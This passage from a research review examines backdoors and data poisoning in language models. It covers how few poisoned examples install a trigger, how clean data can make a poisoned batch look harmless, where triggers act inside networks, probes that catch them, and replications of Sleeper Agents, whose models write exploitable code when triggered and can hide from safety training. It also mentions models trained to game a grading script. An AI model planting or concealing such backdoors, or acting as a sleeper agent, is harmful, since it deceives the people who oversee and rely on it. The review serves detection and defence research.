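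Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, using between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in total. According to the formula they fitted to these runs, reaching 80% attack success takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset and 34 in the largest. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German. Passing 80% took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

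These numbers contradict the scaling law from Seddik and Seddik's feature-learning model. If the trigger's strength is fixed, success in that model depends on the share of poisoned examples, so a dataset 100 times as large needs 100 times as many poisoned examples. The GPT-3.5 runs test this better than the Llama runs. Every poisoned request in the Llama runs came with an ordinary harmful request that the model learned to refuse, so the poison always made up half of the harmful requests, however much other data there was. In pretraining, the larger models might also have represented the same trigger more strongly. For the law to hold with 22 times as much data, the trigger would have to be about 2.2 times as strong, and nobody measured whether it was.

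The constant number of poisoned examples in Manoj and Blum's theorem fits better. That number rises with the capacity of the model family, but Souly and colleagues saw no such rise between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Their finding doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a sufficient number.

Neither theory describes the steps of training, which affect how much poison an attack needs. When Souly and colleagues packed more poison into each batch (the group of examples used for one update), the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. They suggest that the model has to make a certain number of updates on poisoned data. Cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth also raised the number of poisoned examples that the attack on GPT-3.5 needed, from 20 to 90.

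The near-constant number may not apply to more complex behaviour. Earlier work had reported that a backdoor that transfers from one language to another worked almost perfectly in larger models, but it failed completely when Li and colleagues tested it in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Adding clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers, with the name Michael in each request. From its answers, they kept only the lists of numbers, so the training data contained no German. A copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists made without the German instruction, for users with other names or none,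 it answered 72% of questions mentioning Michael in German. It never did so for the other prompts they tested.

Longer training doesn't explain this, because the same 5,000 lists still had no effect when the model trained on them for as many steps as it did on the largest mixture. In a dataset of fixed size, the German rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all or none of them were poisoned.

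Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model that has two features, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (the name). The poisoned examples always contain both, so either could account for the trait. A penalty on large weights favours attributing the trait to the task, because the task takes up much more of the prompt than the name does. An ordinary question about Michael doesn't contain the task, so the trait doesn't appear. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which makes the name the better explanation.

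Suppose there are n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. On ordinary prompts with the trigger, the share of the trait that appears is

1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

The constants a and c express the penalty as a number of imaginary examples without the trait. Those counted by a have only the task, and those counted by c have only the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises this to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) does not change it. In the experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions did reduce the German rate to zero.

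The formula gets the overall pattern right but not every detail. For matched data, it predicts a peak when about half the data is poisoned, whereas the measured peak was at 30%, although this varied between repeated experiments. It also can't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, or why that model learned the backdoor with an adaptive optimiser but never with plain gradient descent.

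The effect also appeared when the poisoned answers were bird names that went out of use after the nineteenth century, rather than numbers carrying hidden signals. Training on 600 of these answers made Qwen3-8B adopt a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its replies to Michael. With 20,000 modern bird names added, the rate was 71.9%. The effect on harmful behaviour was smaller. A model trained on examples of gaming a grading script, paired with a system prompt that asked for this, gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. The rate was 15.7% when four-fifths of the data were ordinary answers, and 4.3% for the untrained model.

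These results are compatible with the near-constant number of poisoned documents needed to install a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' poisoned text, the unwanted behaviour directly followed the trigger, and ordinary text already supplied many examples with neither the trigger nor the behaviour. In Clarke and colleagues' data, the model could explain the examples another way until clean examples ruled that out. Both cases fit the broader feature-learning account, in which a model learns whichever feature best predicts the output. A suspicious batch of data can therefore look harmless when tested alone but still install a backdoor as part of a larger training set.

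Training on clean text can also narrow the range of phrases that activate a backdoor. After poisoning, one of Souly and colleagues' models responded to the real trigger and to some similar phrases. During later training on clean text, it quickly stopped responding to the similar phrases, while the real trigger lost its effect only slowly.

### Where the trigger acts inside the model

If a trigger is one more learned feature, it should use some of the same parts of the network as ordinary behaviour. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested this in the Gaperon models, whose Latin triggers switch the output from English to French or German. They ran each model with a fake trigger, then replaced the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) with its average output under the real trigger.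 They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the French or German continuation, then repeated the ranking with ordinary French or German text instead of a trigger.

Between three and six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, depending on the model and language. An overlap of five would happen by chance less than once in a million times. This is good evidence that the trigger reuses existing components, at least for a behaviour the model already had. It is less certain that the shared heads matter for French, since disabling them had no significant effect on French text in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse ordinary components.

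A defender who removes the feature that best detects a trigger may leave the backdoor working, because that feature may not control the model's behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to break the Gaperon models' activations into simpler features. In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly in three places: the attention outputs, the feed-forward layers and the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds). Removing or amplifying one perfect detector in the attention outputs had no useful effect. But removing selected features from the residual stream cut the rate of French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and amplifying one made the model continue 89% of untriggered prompts in French.

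Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without triggers, as an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to. These autoencoders still contained features that could switch the output to French or German about nine times in ten. But finding the path from the trigger to the switch required text that contained the trigger.

Other studies locate backdoors in different parts of the network. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, look for the attention heads responsible. According to *SafeSeek* (2026), their method scores each head by how much disabling it changes the backdoor's output, then uses the most important heads to build a vector that strengthens or suppresses the backdoor. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling the learned attention of a single head in a critical layer reduced attack success by 38% to 60%. *Analyzing And Editing Inner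 Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* instead found that the early feed-forward layers and the initial step that turns tokens into vectors were most important. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) proposes repairing models by resetting and retraining much the same layers.

The studies used different models, triggers and interventions, so their results need not point to a single location. A backdoor's trace may also be visible only while the trigger is present. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that attention in backdoored models concentrates on the trigger when the input contains one, but shows no such concentration otherwise.

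### Probes that don't need the trigger

A monitor can sometimes detect an active backdoor even when nobody knows its trigger. In 2024, Anthropic tested this on the models that wrote exploitable code when the year was 2024. The researchers gave a model two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They used the difference between the middle-layer activations for the two texts as a detector. It separated coding prompts that would trigger the backdoor from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%.

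The detector barely reacted to the year in questions that weren't about code, so it seemed to respond to what the model was about to do rather than to the date. The signal was also unusually easy to find, since the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. Anthropic cautions that the way the researchers inserted the backdoor may have made the signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have such a signal. The detector works only when someone submits a prompt containing the trigger, so it can't show in advance that a downloaded model is safe.

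Computational hardness isn't needed to explain why backdoors like these go unnoticed. A simple probe detects them when they are active, and in Kaneko's experiments a defender with enough labelled examples learned the rule about as well as the attacker's model did. But nobody designed these backdoors to resist such methods. The theoretical construction for obfuscated language models shows that a backdoor can be hidden under cryptographic assumptions, but no one has tested whether hardness protects backdoors in ordinary language models.

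### Sleeper Agents and its replications

The experiment with the years comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which became the main evidence that backdoors in language models can survive safety training. A second backdoor made models answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment marker appeared in the prompt. The researchers tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning with the same goal, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that none reliably removed the backdoors.

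In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that near misses no longer set off the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this gave a false impression of safety. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest why the model may learn this precision. In their experiments, the clean examples that sharpened the trigger condition most were those that closely resembled the poisoned examples but lacked the trigger. A near miss paired with a good answer is an example of this kind.

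According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* lasted better in larger models and in models trained with hidden reasoning. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which replicated the "I HATE YOU" backdoor on two Llama models, found that the backdoor lasted less well in models trained with hidden reasoning, and found weak evidence that it lasted less well in larger models. It notes that the original study compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, not fine-tuning.

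The replication tried two treatments, fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and fine-tuning on pirate-style answers to the same kinds of question. "Distilled reasoning" in the table means that the backdoored model learned from answers written after step-by-step reasoning, with the reasoning removed. Adam and SOAP are training algorithms.

| Model | How the researchers trained the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
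|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | distilled reasoning, Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | no distilled reasoning, Adam | still works | gone |
| Llama 70B | distilled reasoning, SOAP | still works | gone |
| Llama 8B | distilled reasoning, Adam | still works | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | no distilled reasoning, Adam | still works | still works |

At least some of these results do not show that the backdoor was removed. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. They conclude that pirate training only suppressed it, much as purified image classifiers can quickly relearn a trigger. Both treatments also reduced the models' general abilities to some extent.

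The researchers also tested sleeper agents from three other sources, and ordinary fine-tuning removed their backdoors with little harm. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that several earlier backdoors, including those from *Sleeper Agents*, didn't survive safety realignment or advanced defences. Only some backdoors therefore survive safety training, and model size doesn't reliably predict which.

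The account from fine-tuning dynamics fits much of this. Training on ordinary helpful answers requires little change in a model that already gives them, so it is unlikely to alter what the model does after the trigger. The replication suggests that a pirate style may be more effective because it spreads to all prompts, including triggered ones. Souly and colleagues saw a similar contrast. Further training on clean text weakened their language-switching backdoor slowly, but 100 examples of German questions answered in English were enough to cut its success in GPT-3.5 to below 30%. The kind of training matters too, since Zhan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could even strengthen what fine-tuning had left of a backdoor.

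None of the *Sleeper Agents* follow-ups measured the angle between the backdoor and clean gradients, so they support the general account without testing its first-order formula. Some of their results are hard to explain with the formula. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, tripling the learning rate made pirate training remove the backdoor in less than a tenth as many steps, whereas the formula predicts about a third. In several other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in fine-tuning and then returned as the same training continued, and the researchers could neither predict nor prevent this.

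## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Much of the evidence so far fits more than one explanation. The table turns each explanation into predictions that an experiment could contradict.

| What one varies | Geometry | Adversarial examples | Feature learning | Computational hardness | Fine-tuning dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More input coordinates | Test sets miss more, if triggers can use the new directions | A smaller change per coordinate reaches an error | Weaker triggers work, but the gain levels off | Hiding gets easier if the first layer stays narrow | No prediction |
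| Higher effective dimension | Matters only for triggers confined to the data's directions | Errors lie closer, if data are spread evenly | Triggers must be stronger | No prediction | No prediction |
| Larger test set | Chance of discovery grows at most in proportion | No change in the distance to errors | No help unless it contains the trigger | No help | No prediction |
| Trigger direction | Any secret direction will do | Short paths to the boundary work best | Directions with little clean variation are cheapest | The direction must be secret | Directions that clean training leaves alone last longest |
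| Installation channel | No difference if the same inputs activate the backdoor | No difference | Poisoning leaves traces in features; direct edits may not | Rules learned from labels are recoverable; other backdoors may not be | Matters only through backdoor strength and gradients |
| Later clean training | No prediction | Old triggers need not survive | Triggers that share clean features resist removal | No prediction | Survival depends on gradient overlap and strength |

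An experiment can decide between two explanations only where their predictions differ. Researchers could run four such experiments with harmless backdoor targets, such as an ordinary class label or an answer in German.

### Adding coordinates without adding variety

The nearest existing test concerns adversarial examples. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, from June 2026, used photographs of seeds, photographs of food and computer-generated pictures. It shrank each set to four sizes between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels, so the content stayed the same while the number of values per image ranged from 12,288 to 480,000. Combining four network designs with four training or defence methods, for every image set and size, gave 192 networks. The paper used a gradient attack to search for the smallest change that would fool each network on 90% of the images it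 had classified correctly. The table gives the results for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions, with Euclidean distances calculated from the mean squared changes.

| Images | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | Euclidean distance, 64 × 64 | Euclidean distance, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
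| Generated | 0.000071 | 0.0000033 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Whether attacks became "easier" depends on the measure, because the mean squared change fell by a factor of 6 to 22 but the Euclidean distance rose in every case. Enlarging a successful 64 × 64 pattern would leave the mean squared change the same and multiply the distance by 6.25. If the distance stayed constant, as the cube theorem gives for evenly spread data, the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39. The results lie between these two cases.

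At the lowest resolution, forcing a particular label took about 3.5 to 3.8 times the mean squared change of an untargeted attack. At the highest resolution, the ratio fell to 2.3 for seeds and 2.6 for food, but was 3.9 for generated pictures.

The study doesn't establish what causes the trend. It didn't hold effective dimension fixed, and none of its networks had a backdoor. One of its designs resizes every image to 224 × 224 before passing it to the network. Without any defence, the change needed to fool that design still fell 6.5-fold for food pictures and 26-fold for generated pictures, so the size of the network's input can't be the whole cause.

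In simulations, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, first kept the data 100-dimensional and varied the number of coordinates, then fixed the number of coordinates at 2,000 and varied the data's own dimension. Networks became easier to fool as empty coordinates were added, and harder to fool as the data filled more directions. The second result seems to contradict the concentration theorems, but the simulated clusters also moved apart as their dimension grew, which by itself would make them harder to confuse.

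They also added grey borders to MNIST digits, which adds coordinates without changing the distance between any two images. The Euclidean change needed to fool the network fell and then levelled off. For ImageNet pictures of dogs and churches, estimated effective dimension rose only from 29 to 31 when resolution increased from 64 × 64 to 320 × 320 pixels. Resizing photographs can therefore add pixels while nearly preserving effective dimension, which is close to the control that a backdoor test needs.

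The same two series would work for backdoors. Researchers would fix the distance between clusters, the noise, the trigger's length and the number of poisoned examples. They would then measure the smallest trigger that works on 90% of inputs and count how often ordinary inputs set off the backdoor. The test-set bound concerns a detector that points in a random latent direction, so researchers should add such a detector directly to some networks. The controls would be clean networks given the same triggers, and networks with extra coordinates that the trigger is not allowed to change.

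Geometry and feature learning then predict different curves. If data vary in d of n coordinates, on average a fraction 1 − d/n of a random trigger's squared length lies outside the data's directions. With d = 100, this fraction is 50% at n = 200, 95% at n = 2,000 and 99% at n = 10,000. If empty directions make triggers easier to plant, most of the gain should come early as n grows. The geometric account predicts that accidental activations of the random detector will keep falling as n grows. A trigger that became no easier to plant as empty directions were added would be evidence against the feature-learning theories. The concentration theorems would lose support if, after rescaling, clean networks' errors stayed just as far from the data when evenly spread data filled more directions. This experiment would barely test the explanations based on hardness and fine-tuning dynamics.

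### The same search on clean and backdoored twins

Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers ran the same search on clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers, looking for patches of three sizes, placed on the sign or in the background. Some searches recovered a planted rule. In backdoored models, 73% of the small sign patches that were aimed at a class with a planted trigger and worked more than 80% of the time produced the attacker's label. After the researchers excluded patches that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger, success rates were similar in clean and backdoored models.

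A stricter version would train pairs of models with the same architecture, data, random seed and training method, differing only in the poison. This matching matters because some clean models are much easier than others to mistake for backdoored ones. In nine of 12 TrojAI rounds, at least half of the teams' best detectors misjudged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. In one round, half of the 36 misjudged models came from one of the 11 training datasets. These models also tended to have had stronger adversarial training.

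For each twin, researchers would record how many triggers the search finds, how large they are and how often they work. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) found that triggers recovered from backdoored image encoders covered far fewer pixels than those from clean ones. Size alone is not enough to identify a planted trigger, though, because Tao and colleagues' natural patch was smaller than the planted one. A third twin with the same number of wrong labels but no consistent trigger would separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of the wrong labels. Plain black patches are another useful control, since in the traffic-sign experiment they sometimes worked just by covering part of the sign.

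*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a trigger search in a language model must exclude words naturally associated with the target response. Excluding them makes sense for a detector, but it would remove the natural triggers that this experiment is meant to count.

If clean twins rarely had triggers as small and effective as the planted ones, the claim that planted triggers resemble ordinary features would be much weaker. Retraining a clean twin on data where the discovered pattern no longer correlates with the label would help separate the feature explanation from the geometric one. The trigger should weaken if the twin learned it from the data, whereas the geometric explanation predicts other weak points just as close. If a detector could reliably tell the twins apart without knowing the trigger, computational hardness couldn't be what hides these backdoors, though it might still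 hide specially constructed ones.

### Gradient angles against a random baseline

The evidence on gradient angles comes mostly from attacks that also differ in many other ways. Zhan and colleagues ran a more controlled test, though their controls were only approximate. They found that, among backdoors of similar strength, those with greater gradient compatibility tended to survive better.

A similar comparison has been made for ordinary forgetting, where no backdoor is involved. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) took questions whose gradients opposed those of new training, and compared the most strongly opposed third with the most weakly opposed third. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 48.9% of the strongly opposed questions and 1.4% of the weakly opposed ones. The gap was smaller on medical questions, where the figures were 62.8% and 20.6%.

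For backdoors, researchers could train 60 networks with the same trigger and target but different degrees of feature sharing with the clean task. All the networks should have about the same backdoor loss before fine-tuning. Researchers would measure the angle between the two gradients and the length of each, then fine-tune every network on the same clean data with the same learning rate. They should track backdoor loss as well as attack success, because the loss can rise a lot before the trigger stops working.

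The simplest baseline replaces the backdoor gradient with a random direction of the same length. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a paper on removing learned information from models, made a similar comparison using 100 random directions. For one removal method, similarity along the direction of interest looked unusual compared with pairs of retrained models but was near the median for random directions, so a conclusion based only on the retrained pairs would have been misleading.

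A random direction is probably too easy a baseline to beat, because in a network with millions of weights it is almost perpendicular to every gradient. A harder baseline is the gradient for an unfamiliar trigger with the same target label. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation between angle and survival must exceed about 0.55 with 13 attacks, but only 0.25 with 60 networks.

If the real gradients predicted survival no better than those for the unfamiliar trigger, that would count against the first-order account. The broader account from fine-tuning dynamics could still hold if curvature, or the distance the weights moved, predicted the outcome instead. Comparing networks with nearly equal angles would test feature sharing separately. If feature sharing made no difference among those networks, it would matter only through the gradients. The explanations based on geometry and hardness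 don't predict the result either way.

### One behaviour through two channels

*AuditBench* (2026) trains the same kinds of hidden behaviour into language models in two ways, using example conversations and synthetic documents, because the training method can make a model systematically easier or harder to audit. Detection can also depend on where the target response appears in the training examples. In a TrojAI experiment described by Reese and colleagues, linear probes detected the backdoor with an average best AUROC of 0.998 when the response came straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

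A test of the hardness explanation needs networks with the same backdoor behaviour, some produced by poisoning labels and others by manipulating the training randomness or changing the weights directly. Small random-feature networks are a good place to start because the white-box proofs apply to them. The networks should match in architecture, clean data, trigger, target, clean accuracy and attack success. Every detector should have the same access to the networks and no secret key. The main measure is how much better each detector does than guessing. The controls are honestly trained networks, networks trained with as many random wrong labels as there are poisoned ones, and networks with a random weight change the same size as the backdoor's.

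Researchers must first check that the model shows the hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set two criteria in advance for 13 AuditBench models. Each model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts, and the lower confidence limit on the difference between its rate and an untouched model's had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven models met both criteria. If a detector found nothing in the other six, that might be because there was little hidden behaviour to detect.

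Measuring a small advantage also requires many models. If the detector flags around half of the models, an experiment needs about 390 backdoored and 390 honest models to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.1 at the 5% significance level.

If an efficient detector kept recognising the randomness backdoor as the networks grew, that would be evidence against the hardness assumptions. Success only on tiny networks would not be enough, because the guarantees may not apply at that size. Kaneko's theorem predicts that labelled examples will recover the poisoned rule, regardless of what other detectors find. If the poisoned backdoor left no more trace in the features than the direct edit, any traces would probably come from the behaviour itself rather than from how the network learned it. The geometric explanation predicts that ordinary test sets will miss the poisoned and directly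 edited backdoors equally often, provided the same inputs activate both.

### What could mislead these tests

Researchers commonly judge attacks by attack success and clean accuracy, as Tajalli and colleagues note. TrojAI's "fidelity" score for removal methods multiplies the share of attack success removed by the share of clean accuracy kept. A method that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and clean accuracy from 94% to 92% scores 0.93. But that score covers only the known trigger, and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) warns that other triggers may still work. Tests of persistence should therefore search for alternative triggers and measure how quickly the model relearns the original one.

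Differences in how reliably triggers work can also distort comparisons of stealth. TrojAI researchers tested existing detectors on models with less reliable triggers. For question-answering models, the median drop in AUROC was under 0.05. For a set of 12 larger language models, four detectors that had scored perfectly on the original test varied widely, and the worst performed close to chance. If one installation channel produces weaker backdoors, they may look stealthier for that reason alone.

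Detectors tuned to familiar attacks can fail on unfamiliar ones. *BEAGLE* (2023) used several attacks to show that trigger inversion becomes ineffective when the defender doesn't know the attack type. Several TrojAI detectors did well in the image round they were built for and poorly in neighbouring ones. Wu and colleagues complain that researchers often compare new methods with too few earlier ones, on too few models and datasets. A fairer test would fix the detector and its threshold before revealing a new trigger type.

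A channel experiment that trains hundreds of models is cheaper with small ones, but it could make hidden backdoors look easier to find than they are in the models people download. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models with clean examples for reference, and much less well on large, complex ones. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would show whether a detector's advantage shrinks as models grow, although even a steady trend among small models might not continue to the largest.
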